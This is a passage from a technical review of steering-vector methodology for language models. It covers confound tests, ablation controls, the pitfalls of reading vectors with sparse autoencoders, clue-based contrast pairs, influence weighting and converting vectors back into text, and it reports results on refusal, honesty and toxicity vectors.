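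These scores measure what the vector tracks, but not how adding it changes the model's behaviour. To test that, the researcher can add the vector while the model processes harmless requests and ask it whether each request could cause harm. The model is told to answer "No" if the request could cause harm in half of the trials, and "Yes" if it could in the other half. A harmfulness vector should make the model more likely to judge the requests harmful in both halves. A vector that favours refusal words should make "No" more likely in both. If the vector mixes the two, both effects favour the same answer when "No" means "harmful" and oppose each other when "Yes" does, so the verdict should change more often in the first case.

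### Tests on questions the model already answers correctly

Yuan and Vlachos turn the idea of opposite predictions into a general procedure. The researcher finds related questions that the model answers with at least 95% accuracy and whose correct label differs from the one steering is meant to produce, then applies the vector to all of them and counts the new errors. A vector that improves reasoning should leave these answers unchanged, while one that favours a label should introduce errors, as theirs did.

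Two further experiments support this diagnosis. Adding a constant to the desired label's logit gave the same accuracy as the vector on three other reasoning tests. Adding the vector only at the final label produced the full benefit, while adding it only during the model's written reasoning produced none. A similar check would work for refusal vectors. If raising the logits of "Sorry" and "I cannot" had the same effect as a vector across many prompts, there would be little reason to think the vector carries a decision to refuse.

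However, they write that no steering strength fixed the contradictions without damaging the other answers, but the accuracies they list for applying the vector to everything are 100% at strengths of 0.25 to 1.0. The damage appears only at 1.5, the strength they chose, and above. If those figures are right, the same vector would have passed the test at a lower strength, so anyone using this procedure should test several strengths.

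### Removing a suspected confound

Removing a component from a vector and steering again shows whether the effect depends on that component. For example, removing topic from Xenos and colleagues' skewed vectors restored steering, but removing the refusal direction from Li and colleagues' trait vectors left most of the side effect in place.

If the effect disappears instead, the result is ambiguous. The component may have caused the effect, or removing the component may have also removed part of the concept. Removing it also shortens the vector, which could weaken steering by itself. For example, removing a direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the vector leaves 80% of its length. Rescaling the vector to its original length corrects for this.

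When testing whether removing a suspected confound from a steering vector changes its effect, a random direction is a poor control. In thousands of dimensions, it has almost no overlap with the vector, so removing it changes almost nothing. A fairer control would be an unrelated direction with the same cosine similarity to the vector as the suspected confound.

### Reading a vector with a sparse autoencoder

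Feeding a steering vector directly into a sparse autoencoder gives a misleading list of the vector's components. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried this with a corrigibility vector from Gemma 2 2B. The two most active features had values of 95 and 36. When they gave the autoencoder a vector of zeros, the same two features had values of 89 and 36, so the list of features gave almost no information about corrigibility.

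An autoencoder of this kind computes its features as

$$f(a) = \sigma(W a + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Ordinary activations contain large parts that hardly vary between texts, and the autoencoder learns a bias $b$ that offsets them. Subtracting one side of a contrast from the other removes those parts, so the bias has nothing left to offset and switches features on by itself. Making the vector longer doesn't help, because the missing parts are still missing.

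The rule against negative values causes a separate problem. Of the features that were active on either side of the corrigibility pairs, 51% were more active on the negative side. A steering vector reduces these features, but the autoencoder gives them a value of zero and can give an unrelated feature a positive value instead. For example, one feature was active on the negative texts, and another pointed almost the opposite way, with a cosine similarity of −0.82. Because the vector pointed away from the first feature, the autoencoder gave the second a positive value, although the second was rarely active on any of the texts.

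Mayne and colleagues suggest running the autoencoder on the activations from each side of the contrast pairs, then subtracting the results. The autoencoder then gets the kind of input it was trained on, and the differences can be negative. Khindkar and Povarova did essentially this when they ranked features by the difference between each feature's average activation on harmful and ordinary prompts.

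Hiramatsu and colleagues, who train an autoencoder on the differences between activations, name each feature by steering with it. A language model compares the steered and unsteered answers and reports the most prominent new concept. If it reports similar concepts for many different instructions, they count the feature as purer. But this only measures consistency, so a vector that always pushed a model towards the same wrong label would also count as pure.

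### Building pairs from clues

Better pairs leave fewer confounds to find. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang and colleagues build vectors that replace one word with another, and they present each list of clues as a guessing game. The two lists in a pair share two or three clues, and each has four or five more that fit only one of the words.

For every pair of words, GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of lists, which then pass through four filters:

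- A word check removes lists that contain the answer, a close synonym or vague words such as "thing", and pairs whose lengths differ too much.
- A second call to GPT-4o checks, among other things, that the shared clues fit both words and that nothing gives the answer away.
- A classifier tries to tell the positive and negative lists apart from the model's activations, and the researchers drop lists that it can't separate well enough.
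- A final check merges near-duplicates.

About 130 pairs remain, roughly a quarter. The classifier filter accepts lists that are easy to separate for any reason, including a confound, so the other filters have to remove the confounded lists.

The researchers built vectors for 15 target words and had GPT-4o score continuations of unfinished sentences on a scale from 0 to 2. These are the average scores for Llama-3.1-8B, alongside those of a baseline that subtracts one of the two words' input embeddings from the other.

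| Sentence | Example for steering from "treasury" to "bank" | Clue vector | Embedding baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | Already calls for "bank" | 1.28 | 0.43 |
| Related concept | Calls for "treasury" | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated concept | Calls for "clinic" | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The score of 1.28 is weaker evidence of replacement than it looks, because the unsteered model usually completes those sentences with the target word anyway. The related sentences are a better test, and their average score was closer to a partial shift than a clear one. The low score on unrelated sentences is good evidence of precision, especially as the vector barely reduced the fluency of the text.

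Using more than one source (negative) word helped. Vectors from different source words to the same target had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to 0.4. When Wang and colleagues averaged five of these vectors, the score on related sentences rose to 0.79, and the averaged vector scored 0.59 on source words left out of the average. The additive picture predicts an improvement. If the target and all the source words are perpendicular directions of equal length, a vector from one source word has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the target. Averaging over five source words raises this to 0.91, because each source word then contributes only a fifth as much.

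A smaller test on behaviours compared clue vectors with vectors from the multiple-choice pairs of Panickssery and colleagues. It used 120 requests per behaviour where the model should refuse or disagree, and 100 where it should not.

| Behaviour | Where it is wanted, clues | Where it is wanted, multiple choice | Elsewhere, clues | Elsewhere, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.66 | 1.36 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
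| Honesty instead of flattery | 1.54 | 1.24 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

The clue vectors did better in both conditions. A difference in steering strength alone would not easily explain this, since stronger steering should raise both scores. Wang and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they had to choose the source words for behaviours by hand. Researchers testing any refusal vector could usefully copy their separate test on prompts that don't call for refusal, and the trial run Ong and colleagues used to screen their test prompts.

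### Weighting the examples

Some examples that pass a filter still express the concept better than others, and giving them more weight can bring the vector closer to the concept. Suppose half of the positive texts have 4 units of the concept and 1 of an unwanted topic, while the other half have 1 unit of the concept and 4 of the topic. If the negative texts have neither, equal weighting gives the vector (2.5, 2.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the concept. Giving the better half 80% of the weight produces (3.4, 1.6) and raises the similarity to 0.90.

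Dixon and colleagues set the weights with influence scores. A score estimates how much a little extra training on an example would make completions that contain the concept, such as "striding giraffe", more likely relative to completions that don't, such as "soaring cloud". Examples score higher if they would strengthen the concept while changing the model's other predictions little. Each layer has its own scores, so an example can have a large weight in one layer and almost none in another.

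Both methods rescale and shift every entry of the activation instead of adding a fixed vector. This makes the activations for ordinary text more like those for the concept text, or less like them when the aim is to suppress the concept. One method computes the changes with a formula, and the other learns them for all layers together. In each cell below, the first figure is without weighting and the second is with it.

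| Measure | Gemma-2-2B, formula | Gemma-2-2B, learned | Llama-3.2-3B, formula | Llama-3.2-3B, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 8.3% / 3.1% | 9.5% / 1.8% | 25.7% / 17.7% | 10.1% / 5.2% |
| MMLU accuracy while reducing toxicity | 52% / 44% | 52% / 52% | 52% / 28% | 55% / 55% |
| Probability given to true answers | 40% / 48% | 35% / 36% | 45% / 47% | 40% / 40% |
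| Answers that mention a chosen object | 71% / 72% | 54% / 58% | 25% / 3% | 29% / 42% |
| MMLU accuracy while adding the object | 47% / 27% | 50% / 49% | 43% / 29% | 50% / 41% |

Weighting helped most clearly with toxicity under the learned method, cutting toxic continuations by about four-fifths in Gemma and nearly half in Llama without lowering MMLU accuracy. With the formula, some of the improvement may come from disrupting the model more, because accuracy fell to 44% in Gemma and 28% in Llama, near the 25% that guessing would give. For truthfulness, weighting made little difference to the learned method. It may help most with broad concepts such as toxicity, whose examples vary widely, as Dixon and colleagues expected.

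The influence scores ranked examples differently from a simpler score based on activations, with correlations of 0.32 across examples and 0.50 across layers, but they don't necessarily isolate the concept better. They depend on the completions that define the concept, so if those completions share a confound, weighting by the scores will favour examples that share it too.

### Turning a vector back into text

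Akar works in the opposite direction, from a vector to an input, and asks whether adding text to a prompt can bring a model's activations close to those that steering would produce. The thesis's main example is a vector built from German and English versions of the same questions and answers.

Adding the vector directly made Gemma-2-2B answer in German on 90% of 30 English prompts. Inputs optimised separately for each prompt did so on 86.7%, one answer fewer, and on 96.7% with Qwen3-1.7B. For refusal, the optimised inputs matched steering less closely.

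Optimised text is usually unreadable, so it reveals little about the vector by itself. Akar therefore also had a language model rewrite the text fluently halfway through the search. For Gemma, a single text optimised for many prompts worked on 73.3% of new prompts without this step and on 96.7% with it. A researcher can guess from a readable text what the vector contains, but the model that rewrote the text may have supplied some of the meaning. To test the guess, the researcher could use prompts with and without the text as a new contrast pair, then compare the resulting vector's effects with the original's on prompts that contain the concept without its likely confounds, or the confounds without the concept.
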